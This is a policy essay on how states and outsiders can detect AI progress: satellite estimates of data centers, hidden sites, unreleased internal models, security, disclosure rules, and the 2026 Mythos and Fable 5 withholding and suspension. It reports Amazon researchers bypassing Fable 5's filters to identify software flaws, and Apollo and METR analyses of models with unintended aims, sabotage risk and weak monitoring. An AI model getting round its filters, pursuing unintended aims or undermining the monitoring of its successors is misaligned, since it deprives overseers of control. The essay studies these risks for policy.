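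Images of Colossus 2, Elon Musk's data center in Memphis, show how accurately outsiders can estimate a site's power capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site at 946 megawatts and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. An image from September 2025 shows 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. Musk's company SpaceX gave investors a similar figure when it prepared to sell shares, saying that the first cluster at the site had about 110,000 processors and used about 210 megawatts. Researchers can also use images to check for exaggeration. Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but Epoch's researchers found cooling for only 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

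The method also works in a country whose companies disclose less. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but one zone has so few cooling towers that Cottier and Bye judged it unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers. Colored smears around the fans showed that three of the four were running their cooling. Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's chip sales that these three buildings hold about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The fourth building was not yet running, but a local government announcement revealed when construction had finished (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*, 2026).

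The estimates have large errors but are still useful. Epoch's analysis suggests that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Chip counts are less certain because they also depend on guesses about which chips a building holds and how full it is. For Horinger, the 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the upper end is far below Colossus 2, so a government could still be confident about which site was bigger. Occasionally the method fails badly. Epoch's researchers once mistook one kind of cooling for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size.

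Epoch's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest may be in ordinary smaller sites that nobody is trying to hide. Customs records can help fill the gap, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses them to estimate each country's chip imports. Large orders can also leak because they involve many people outside the buyer's control. In September 2026, unnamed insiders revealed that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, 2026).

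None of this shows what the chips are used for. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner, and AI companies often keep such arrangements secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without something like a rule requiring providers to identify their customers.

### How large a site could a state hide?

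Epoch studies sites whose owners mostly don't try to conceal them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a data center must be before outsiders overlook it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks odd on a building that size. A site with 1,000 has cooling like a hospital's or a hotel's, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container. The paper relies heavily on one test, in which a program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

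A state that deliberately conceals its data centers can keep larger ones secret. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. Horinger, one of the biggest AI data centers in China, falls within that range. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, which might be noticeable on the power grid. But Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a state might generate the power secretly. Baker and colleagues write that inspectors would struggle to find an underwater data center, though the suppliers of its specialized parts might reveal it.

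Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, similarly judge that remote monitoring can find large sites and unusual patterns in energy use, imports and payments, but is weak against determined concealment and reveals little about software. These limits matter more as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

### Why counting chips misleads

Anthropic is one of the most closely watched AI companies, but outsiders typically overestimated the computing power used to train its Claude models. Kaplan (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed this in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms,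 according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). AI companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish accepted that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic.

In training, an H100 chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would need about 29 days. A site small enough to hide could therefore train a model comparable to many of the Claude models of 2026. It would struggle to do a leading laboratory's other work, because researchers also need chips for experiments and for running the finished model.

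backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called the news very bad for agreements that rely on monitoring chips. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training runs, replied there that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones. Nesov nevertheless cut an estimate for one family of Claude models from about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing to about 25,000. If a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of two about a company that sells its models openly, estimates of a secret project deserve even less trust.

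American officials had learned a similar lesson from DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model on January 20, 2025, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. DeepSeek had reported training V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Satellites can reliably detect only much larger clusters. But the 2,048 figure covered only the final training run, and the research company SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of that generation.

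DeepSeek had hidden very little. It let the public try a preview of R1 in November 2024 and published V3's design and training costs that December. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, later said that the White House had been watching the company since 2023. The officials surprised by R1 could have read most of the evidence weeks or months earlier, but many Americans assumed that export controls on chips would keep Chinese models further behind. A rival can overlook a lead that nobody is concealing because it assumes the lead isn't possible, at least until a release proves it wrong.

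Capability is easiest to judge once the public can use a model, because independent testers then score it within days. If a company delays the release, outsiders must rely on leaks or on what the company chooses to publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what goes on inside AI laboratories. In late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published their models' pretraining loss over time. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan noted that companies rarely share such data. Even this measure doesn't capture what a model gains in the second stage, when developers train it to solve problems and write code.

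### Protecting the methods

Companies seem to guard their methods more closely than their results. METR, an organization that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers.

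Methods are also easier to steal than models. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) rates the security of model weights separately from that of algorithmic secrets, and the two differ greatly in size. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes, which a thief would need about two and a half days to copy over a 100-megabit connection. A company can limit and monitor transfers of that size, but it can't stop a researcher from remembering which experiment worked.

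Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, took more than a thousand files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers in 2022 and 2023. Ding pasted the text into a note-taking program, saved it as documents and uploaded them to a personal account. Google didn't discover the theft until late 2023. A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Information also leaks from Chinese companies. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* analyzes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder discussed the company's computing infrastructure and training in unusual detail.

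RAND's five security levels describe which attackers a company could withstand:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a modest effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by the leading state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

A national lead in AI would attract operations at RAND's level 5. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to protect its model weights from most attackers, including organized criminals, but explicitly excluded state programs that targeted the company with new techniques or recruited its staff. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended, as a future goal, security roughly at level 4 for a model that could automate AI research, which is still one level short.

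*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no company can meet such threats alone. The leaders and experts consulted for the paper ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI as the most important step. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security services to AI laboratories, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on more than 100 interviews, also warns that a government project would not be easy to secure.

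A leader may not know that it has lost a secret. In September 2025 Google reported that hackers it linked to China had stayed inside the networks of American technology companies, law firms and others for an average of 393 days before anyone noticed. The following month F5, a maker of networking equipment, disclosed that a state's hackers had gained long-term access to its systems and taken source code. Neither case involved the weights of a frontier model. But if hackers stayed that long inside an AI laboratory, its government could spend a year planning around a secret its rival already knew.

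### A leak calculation

A rival could learn of a leading state's hidden model from satellite images, chip suppliers, departing staff, spies or hackers. If each of these five channels independently had a 20% chance of exposing the model in a year, the total chance of exposure that year would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The 20% is only an assumption. With 10% for each channel the total would be 41%, and with 30% it would be 83%.

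The channels are probably not independent, because the same choices affect several of them. A government that vets its researchers carefully probably also checks its suppliers and protects its networks, while a careless one may be lax about everything. Suppose half of all secret projects are careful, with a 5% annual chance of exposure through each channel, and half are careless, with a 35% chance. The average chance per channel is still 20%, but the total chance of exposure falls from 67% to 56%. In the extreme case, where all five channels expose the model together or not at all, the total is only 20%.

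| How long the secret must last | Independent channels | Careful and careless projects | Channels that leak together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24% | 24% | 5% |
| 6 months | 43% | 39% | 11% |
| 9 months | 57% | 49% | 15% |
| 1 year | 67% | 56% | 20% |
| 2 years | 89% | 69% | 36% |

If projects differ in how careful they are, a secret that survives its first year is more likely to survive the second than it was to survive the first. About 87% of the projects still secret after a year would be careful ones, and the chance of exposure in the second year would be 31%. A rival that has heard nothing for a year should therefore not be too reassured by the high average rate of leaks.

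Detection through one channel can also make detection through another more likely. For example, a satellite image of an unexplained power line may prompt a rival to send spies. If the 20% estimates assume a rival that suspects nothing, they are too low, and the total could exceed 67%.

Whether these odds are acceptable depends on the length of the lead, because the leader needs to hide a particular model only until the rival should have something similar. If the rival trails by about six months, the chance of success with independent channels is 57%, compared with 43% for the nine-month model. But a leader that wants to stay ahead without the rival knowing must hide each new model in turn, however short its lead, and the chance of doing that for two years is only 11%.

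Even a modest chance of exposure may discourage a state from starting a secret project. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development and might cheat. With illustrative payoffs of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1 for cheating and getting caught, a 32% chance of timely discovery is just enough to deter cheating. The one-year probabilities in the table exceed 32% in the first two columns but not in the last, so deterrence could depend on how independent the channels are. Discovery must also come early enough for the other country to respond. In Gan's example, the time available shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to less than 6 after two years, because growing computing power lets a cheating country advance faster.

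The harm from exposure also depends on what is exposed. Stolen methods help a rival build a model, while news that one exists may alarm the rival but doesn't by itself help it build one. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That share comes from the assumptions in Gan's model and nobody has measured it, but if it is even roughly right, a leader that can't protect everything should protect its methods before it tries to hide how far ahead it is.

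## Do models kept inside companies hide a nation's progress?

AI companies always have models that the public can't use yet, because engineers must finish a model before the company can sell it. In the meantime, the engineers often use it themselves. A state's AI lead can therefore grow for months before a rival government sees any of it, even if nobody there is trying to hide it.

### Why companies hold models back

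Before releasing a new model, its developer wants to find out whether it might behave unpredictably or help people make weapons, and this testing takes time. In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025), Acharya and Delaney write that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside their companies before release.

A finished model may also cost too much to offer widely. When OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, its best score on one test cost thousands of dollars in computing per puzzle. A company can afford that for a demonstration, or for a research problem it badly wants to solve, but not for millions of subscribers.

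Commercial rivalry is another reason to wait, because a competitor with access to a model can use it to speed up its own work. Google, for example, trained a coding assistant called Gemini for Google on its own data and keeps it for internal use by its engineers. Acharya and Delaney expect this motive to strengthen as models improve at AI research. A model that can do a researcher's job may be worth more to its developer than the fees competitors would pay for it.

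Competition also pushes companies to release their models. They need revenue to pay for chips, and a company that withholds its best model may lose customers to one that doesn't. By 2025, as Brundage pointed out, outside testers were getting only days or weeks with new models, which suggests that companies were often giving in to the pressure to release.

### Commerce or state policy?

In the best-documented American cases, companies seem to have held models back for commercial reasons. On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. It said it wouldn't release a model with that mathematical ability for many months. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, in a public report. A government trying to hide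 a national lead would have wanted neither company to disclose its model.

The American government became more involved in 2026. According to *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, but an export-control order suspended access until July 1. The government has also classified the tests it uses to decide which models need federal review. Neither step hides a model's existence, because the order limited access to a model that was already public knowledge and the classification hides only how officials judge models.

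The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The instruction is state policy, but it mainly protects what the researchers know about methods. There is no public evidence that the Chinese or US government has ordered a company to conceal a frontier model, though such an order would presumably be secret.

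A rival government will find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding a model for commercial reasons or at its own government's request. If an American company delays a model because it is short of chips, Chinese officials may suspect that Washington asked for the delay. The difference matters to them because a company will usually release a model once doing so is profitable, whereas a government might hold it back for as long as the rivalry lasts.

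### How long is the gap?

A few cases have dates that set a minimum for the gap between a model's existence and its release:

| Model | Earliest dated sign of it | What the public got | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | Release, March 14, 2023 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's o3 | Test results, December 20, 2024 | A different version, April 16, 2025 | 117 days |
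| OpenAI's olympiad model | Contest result, July 19, 2025 | No release by August 28, 2025 | 40 days |
| Google's olympiad model | Contest result, July 21, 2025 | A weaker version, August 1, 2025 | 11 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Internal use by July 15, 2026 | A description only, August 14, 2026 | 30 days |

These gaps aren't directly comparable. The gap for GPT-4 starts when training ended, while those for o3 and the olympiad models start when the companies announced results. Company staff had already been using those models by then. "Release" is also ambiguous. Google gave its full olympiad model to a small group of mathematicians and sold subscribers a version it rated at bronze-medal level.

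OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, less than three weeks after announcing the olympiad result of a model that was better at mathematics. A foreign analyst who assumed GPT-5 was the best OpenAI could do would have underestimated the company. Without the olympiad announcement, the analyst would have had no reason to doubt that assumption.

For 2026, the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March. Anthropic announced the model a month later. By July, Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company considered Model 2 noticeably better than its predecessor, Mythos 5, for many internal tasks, but a smaller advance than Mythos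 Preview had been. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 62.8% for Model 2 and 50.3% for Mythos 5 on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers.

In July 2026, the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models was fairly modest. The public learned its size only because Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between two reports, a company could start using a model internally and replace it with a better one.

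### A feedback loop behind closed doors

A model that speeds up AI research helps its developer build the next model sooner, which may speed up research again. Anthropic's researchers already use Model 2 to write software and generate training data. If this feedback loop is strong, the gap between companies' internal and public models can widen even if companies don't delay releases any longer than before.

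Suppose companies in two rival states progress at the same pace and release models three months after they start using them internally. Each has three months of hidden progress, so comparing their public models accurately shows the gap between them. If one company's internal model then doubles the speed of its research, the same three-month delay soon hides what would have been six months of progress at the old pace. The rival government also notices the faster pace three months late.

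The gap grows much more if the company releases only what it needs to stay competitive. If its public models keep improving at the old pace while its internal ones improve twice as fast, hidden progress rises from three months to 15 after a year. If research speeds up again after six months, to four times the old pace, hidden progress reaches 27 months by the end of the year. Foreign analysts see nothing unusual in the public models during that time.

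The example probably exaggerates. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, so faster researchers may have to wait for computing power. A company that holds back its best models also gives up revenue it could spend on chips, and a domestic competitor may release something better and pressure it to release them. Still, nothing in the example requires a large project or a new site that a satellite could photograph.

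Acharya and Delaney point out that the loop makes theft and sabotage more serious. A thief who took a model capable of research would gain a product and could also use it to do research around the clock. If a saboteur corrupted such a model, it might corrupt the models it helped to train. They argue that rivals have a particular reason to target unreleased models, because a state that steals only public ones will always be months behind.

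Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) was the first report devoted to governing internal deployment. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, described two dangers of using AI inside a company to develop more AI. The company might let a model with harmful aims work on its successors and lose control of them, or it could gain enormous economic and political power before outsiders noticed. Apollo recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, decide who may use a model and for what, and share information about it with selected parts of government. It noted that regulators oversee dangerous pathogens and experimental reactors even when they aren't for sale.

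### Who doesn't know?

A rival government may know more about a hidden model than the leading state's own public does, since it has spies, hackers and a strong motive to look. In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says he expects the Chinese government to find out about American AGI whether or not Americans do. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose managers kept it from Congress but not from Moscow. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote with colleagues, Chinese spies steal an American company's best model while the American public is still using older ones.

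The leader's own government has only a partial view of the models kept inside its companies. Acharya and Delaney describe American policymakers as "flying blind," with no reliable way to track what companies have or how well they protect it. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo for IAPS, call the testing of internal models voluntary and uneven. They want intelligence agencies to track the models China is developing, and CAISI, the government's testing center, to negotiate for access to American companies' internal models. An American president could thus end up knowing more about some Chinese models than about a model inside an American company.

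Kokotajlo objects to secrecy mainly because of its effects at home. If only a few teams and executives know about the strongest model, only they can check whether it is safe, and they will be busy and eager to succeed. Thousands of outside experts who might spot a mistake won't know there is anything to examine. The same few people could also use the model to gain power over everyone else, and courts and legislators can't restrain a company from doing something they haven't heard of. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish what their models can do, what goals they train the models to have, and why they believe the models are safe.

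One objection to publishing capabilities is that it makes rivals race harder. Kokotajlo used to worry about this but now expects rivals to race as hard as they can regardless. Sputnik and AlphaGo suggest that a public display can spur rivals, although most governments have since learned that AI matters. Kokotajlo's answer is strongest when the rival's spies already know what the company would publish, because secrecy then withholds a great deal from the public and almost nothing from the rival.

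One security reason to hold a model back is that rivals can't distill it, or train their own models on its answers, if they can't use it. American officials said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on answers from an Anthropic model. Moonshot unveiled K3 about two weeks after Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, but Cain notes that the public evidence doesn't prove the officials' claim and that independent researchers doubt two weeks would have been enough. A delay also gives defenders time. Acharya and Delaney suggest that cybersecurity companies could use an unreleased model to find and fix software flaws before attackers got anything similar.

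Both arguments support restricting access to a model more than they support hiding it. Announcing Fable 5 publicly would not by itself have given Moonshot any answers to train on, and defenders can't use a model they haven't heard of. A leader needs another reason to hide a model's existence, such as fear of preventive attack, and that reason is weak if the rival already knows about the model.

### What the rules require

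California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal models more directly than most laws. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so the state government may learn of a danger without the public finding out.

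The threshold may leave out some important models, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, according to Kaplan. The law also counts training done after the original run, which might put some of them above the threshold. But a company that kept a model below the threshold could use it internally without these duties applying to that model.

Companies also have some freedom in what they promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin said that Anthropic had created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility and said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

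The EU's AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market. It exempts research, testing and development before that point, and its preamble suggests that purely internal use normally isn't covered. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's development and, before release, to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model, including how they have used it to develop other models. European officials may learn about months of internal use only near the end of it. If a company never offers a model in Europe, it may not have to tell them at all.

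The United States once had a broader federal rule. An October 2023 order by President Biden required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then the government has relied on voluntary agreements between CAISI and the developers. Rosen and Covino write that these agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release.

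In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Officials had earlier considered 90 days, according to Mondaq. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but companies may find it risky to refuse access. Because the 30 days count back from a release, it is unclear when officials would see a model that a company planned to keep for internal use. Developers can ask whether a model still under development falls within the order's framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

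The White House finished the framework in August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold for covered models is classified and that officials will share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate." Fortune (2026) adds that the public doesn't know which "trusted partners" will get early access to the models. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since a rival could learn what the government considers dangerous from a published threshold for hacking ability. It is harder to see how a list of partners would help China build a better model, and without one, voters can't tell who benefits from early access.

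### What METR could check

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are a good test of how much outsiders can verify about models they can't use. The earliest covered Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already released. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its claim that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation had since provided better evidence. In a separate review of the model's sabotage risk, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

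Releasing models produced some of the evidence that METR relied on. Only the developer's staff can find faults in an internal model, so a company that stops releasing its best models makes them harder to assess.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claims about whether the models it had in July, including Model 2, might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that Anthropic hadn't intended. The three METR researchers had only the internal version of the risk report to work from and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

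Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the safeguards too much. Their judgment also rests on the limits of July's models, so it may not hold for the next ones, particularly if research is speeding up.

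*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR a closer look at the speed of research from August 12 to October 29, through test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees, so it could place unreleased and public models on the same timeline. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

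These records added a small but important detail to what Anthropic had told the public. In August it had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2," the level it treats as a warning sign. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

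The public can't check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Their agreement did let METR disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. On October 15, before these findings appeared on November 5, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as its own risk team and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

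Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that even good evaluators shouldn't ask the public to accept their verdicts on trust. Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside scientists to see enough evidence to reach their own conclusions, partly so they can tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly with the company. Cotra also observes that AI companies learn about one another's work mainly through public documents. This helps safety methods spread, but it also supports Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the information could speed up other developers. The conflict between openness and secrecy is sharpest for training measurements, because they can reveal methods. The date when employees started using a model would reveal much less.

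A foreign government also gets only the public version, and has less reason than Americans to trust an American evaluator. Chinese officials could learn from METR's reviews that Anthropic had an unreleased model and that AI was roughly doubling the speed of the company's research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that might have persuaded them that the danger was still low.

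## What happened when a leading model was announced but withheld in 2026?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not sell the model to the public. Rival governments learned roughly what the model could do, but they couldn't test it or train their own models on its answers.

On March 29, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior American government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. The press therefore knew the model's name and its main danger nine days before the announcement.

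### What Anthropic showed and what it kept

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times.

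The model could also turn flaws into working attacks, which worried Anthropic's researchers more (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on Firefox flaws that the browser's developers had since fixed. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

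Outsiders couldn't check most of these findings, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic wouldn't describe those publicly. It published digital fingerprints of some of its reports so that it could later prove it had them in April. The British government's AI Security Institute provided better evidence by running its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

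Anthropic let eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use the model, along with more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It called the program Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in free use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, was also an early tester. The agency reportedly found several flaws in its own systems, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA's Most Sensitive Systems 'in Hours'* (2026).

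Anthropic said it restricted the model because other developers would soon have similar ones, and it wanted defenders to fix their software first. It also called the new capabilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology."

A government planning to attack with these flaws would have hidden them, in line with Green and Long's conditions. Anthropic gave up the flaws' value as weapons by reporting them to software developers, but it kept a model that could find more. The repairs also helped rivals, since a Chinese hospital that runs Linux can install the same update as an American one. But none of the launch partners was Chinese, so software used mainly in China probably benefited much less.

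### Released, suspended and restored

Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 had filters that blocked dangerous requests, and anyone could use it.

On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. This was the first time the American government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

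The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its filters. David Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. Albergotti (2026) reported a second motive in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing one unnamed source who said that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company, and no public evidence supports the suspicion.

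Anthropic later tested the Amazon technique on weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but if the result is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability that a Chinese company already offered.

In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the license requirement in a letter (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. By October, vetted security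 professionals could apply for access to a successor, Mythos 5.1.

### Washington and its allies

The best-documented changes in behavior were in the United States. The June order on early government access to powerful models followed weeks of work with Anthropic. In May, while the White House was still deciding what to do, Rosen and Covino wrote that the Mythos disclosure had strengthened the case for government action, though they saw it as one signal among several. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. Anthropic promised to give the government more time with future models before release and to assign staff to help test them.

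Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that the June 12 order might make companies less open with the government. The worry is reasonable because Anthropic had to withdraw its strongest public model for 19 days after telling officials and the public how powerful its models were. Anthropic's conduct so far suggests otherwise, since it described its unreleased Model 2 in a public report that August.

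On June 22 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models would transform hacking within months. They urged organizations to install updates faster and replace old systems, advice they said was not new. The *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published by the NSA, names no company or model. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* interpreted it as meaning that abilities like Fable 5's would soon be widely available. Officials told Axios that rapid progress in China and Japan helped explain the urgency, according to a later *Behind the Curtain* column. The warning is therefore weak evidence that the agencies were reacting to Mythos in particular.

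Allied politicians complained more about the suspension than about the model. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. British member of parliament Al Carns noted that hospitals and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it was suspended. These were only comments, and several came from politicians who already wanted more domestic AI. One company, Japan's Sakana AI, did try to profit from the mood. It launched Fugu Ultra, which switches between publicly available models, and advertised it as free of "the risk of export controls." The launch came less than two weeks after the order, so most of the engineering must have been done earlier.

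Anthropic and others had predicted that a visible American lead would attract allies. The suspension suggests that allies also need some assurance that Washington won't cut them off, as Leicht assumes in proposing guaranteed access.

### Beijing asks for access

China's first known response came at a closed meeting in Singapore, where a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos. The company refused. American officials told the *New York Times* that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecom Live's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

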